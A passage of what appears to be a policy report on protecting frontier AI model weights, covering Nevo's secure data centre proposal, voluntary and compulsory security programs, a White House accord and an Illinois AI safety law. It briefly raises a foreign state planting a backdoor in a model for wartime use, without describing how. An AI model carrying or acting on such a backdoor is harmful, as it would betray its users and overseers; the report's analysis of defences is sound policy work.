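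The program has five parts: software, hardware, people, buildings and security operations. For example, DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software without breaking it. Other agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware and trace where AI components come from. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using a foreign state's methods, such as breaking into buildings and using insiders' passwords. They would then require critical weaknesses to be fixed quickly.

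The most expensive part is a set of SL5 data centres. Nevo would begin with small pilots that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, a pilot could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

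A lab such as the Seattle start-up could then keep its weights in a building that met the standard, even if it did no classified work and never sold anything to the government. But Nevo does not specify which labs could use the building, what they would pay or whether they could take their weights elsewhere.

Nevo advised on the RAND study and helped write the security levels that the study and Nevo's proposal both use, so neither is independent support for the other.

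### What voluntary entry offers, and who might refuse

Voluntary entry could begin under existing powers, while a bill might spend years in Congress. Joining also gives labs help they can't easily buy, such as government vetting and intelligence about foreign spies. Anthropic has asked for faster clearances for people in the AI industry, according to Mitch and colleagues. A lab that joins willingly may also work harder on its security than one trying to satisfy an inspector.

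The intelligence may be of limited use. Interviewees told the RAND researchers that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. Officials can reach uncleared staff with a "tearline", a declassified version of a report that conveys the warning without revealing its source. But a lab could read a tearline without joining a program, so it would have less reason to join.

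The bigger problem is that labs with weak security may not join. A lab that already worries about spies would value the briefings. One that had neglected security to release models faster would see mostly burdens, even though its weights might be easier to steal. Nevo points out that a lab investing heavily in security can fall behind rivals that don't. The lab also bears only part of the damage from an attack. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the lab's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

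Members could also leave when the rules became inconvenient, perhaps just before releasing their most valuable model. Officials might have to lower the standard to keep them.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that commercial companies cannot be expected to defend themselves against a hostile state alone. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For high-risk models, he wants cleared staff, data centres audited by the government, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The new system would avoid the requirement that the government own or control information before classifying it. But Arnold does not explain what legal authority officials would use. Congress would probably have to grant that authority, as it did for nuclear data.

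Compulsory standards also have drawbacks. Strict ones could keep small companies out of the market and slow American labs while Chinese competitors faced lighter rules. The government could reduce these drawbacks by applying the strictest rules only to the most dangerous models, but it would first have to identify those models.

### The White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory system.

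The accord shows that a voluntary scheme can include labs without defence work. Anthropic signed even though the Department of Defense had stopped using its products. But Microsoft and Reflection, which both have agreements for classified defence networks, did not sign.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so the signatories' audits may be hard to compare. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's controls also deal mainly with what a model might do, such as hack into other systems, rather than with who might steal it.

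The governor of Illinois signed a law on 6 July that goes further than those of California and New York by requiring annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, the audits apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Seattle start-up would be exempt until its sales grew.

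A lab above both thresholds must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the lab protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The lab pays the auditor and a share of the state's costs. If it is privately held, it must also tell the state who owns 5% or more of it. DCSA asks similar questions about ownership, but the Illinois text gives officials no power to make a foreign investor give up control.

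These duties give weights limited protection. The lab writes its own plan, so an auditor could find it compliant with a plan that requires little. The lab must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and study it without triggering that duty. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a lab with revenue just above the threshold, the first fine would be at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

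The law also takes effect more slowly than the accord. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure to the state starts in January 2027, and the risk plans and audits start in January 2028.

But a lab would find it much harder to avoid state regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the law covers developers based elsewhere if people in Illinois can use their models. A lab could withdraw from the state, but few would want to give up customers in California and New York too, where similar laws apply.

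Congress may eventually have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bill that would do this, the Great American AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in July.

### Making membership a condition of something labs want

A voluntary program might still bring in reluctant labs if they had to join to get something valuable. Cloud companies, for example, accept FedRAMP's rules because they want federal customers. How well this would work for AI labs depends on the reward.

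Government contracts would not tempt the Seattle start-up. They can also disappear for reasons unrelated to security, as Anthropic's defence work did.

Officials could instead make membership a condition of approving foreign investment, as Australia can already do with DISP. A lab that needed money from a foreign fund might agree to join, but a lab that raised all its money at home would be unaffected. Offering space in one of Nevo's secure data centres might attract more labs if they could train models there, but the pilots would not allow training.

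Relief from other rules may be more promising. The Illinois text lets officials accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of compliance with the state's own act. The federal rules must be at least as strict on incident reporting and must require independent audits. A federal membership program designed to meet those conditions could offer large labs one audit instead of several, even if they sold nothing to the government. The program would have to cover other catastrophic risks as well as theft. The offer would benefit labs only because Illinois had already made audits compulsory.

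Membership becomes less voluntary as a lab's need for the reward grows. If labs had to join a program before releasing a model, membership would amount to a licence, and officials would probably need a new law to require it.

### Whether the government could run it

Australia's experience with DISP suggests that opening a program without enough staff produces queues and weak supervision. American agencies have had similar trouble. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators enforcing health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose. Delays at FedRAMP led some agencies to use cloud services it had not authorised. Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating the cybersecurity guidance in its security program for chemical plants. Compulsory programs can also end, and Homeland Security lost the power to enforce this one when the law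 behind it expired in 2023.

Officials could get to know each frontier lab while there are only a few, but a fixed compute threshold would bring in more labs as computing got cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One lab may own several of these models, but the regulator would still have far more to examine.

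Private auditors could do some of the work, but someone would have to check the auditors too. The RAND researchers cite tests of the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security. Some tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

### State influence and foreign staff

Officials who could inspect a lab, vet its employees or stop its training runs might use those powers for other purposes. The ban on Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. Secrecy would make such pressure harder to detect. AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish the framework for early government access to models in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

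A program could limit this influence by keeping security decisions away from the officials who buy AI. Under RAND's government-enforced model, the regulator would be part of the Department of Commerce, and a five-member board confirmed by the Senate would oversee major enforcement decisions. Labs could also have the right to reply and seek a review, as DISP members do. These safeguards would be weaker if the evidence against a lab was classified, and they would depend on the independence of the board, whose members the president would appoint.

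Foreign employees are a more practical difficulty. If everyone who worked with weights needed a clearance, the limits on clearing non-citizens might force a lab to take some of its best researchers off its models, and those researchers could leave for a foreign competitor. Arnold's plan could have this effect because it requires clearances for staff who work on high-risk models.

A program for protecting weights could use a different kind of vetting. Nevo proposes a screening process for AI staff that would balance security against the need to hire quickly. It might require changes to employment law, and Nevo sees a precedent for these in the nuclear industry. Mitch and colleagues suggest building on the screening that the government already does of people who don't work for it, such as transport workers. Under either approach, a lab could reserve classified briefings for cleared citizens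 and let screened foreign researchers work on its models under strict limits on copying. But officials may struggle to check someone's past in a country whose intelligence service is the main suspected threat.
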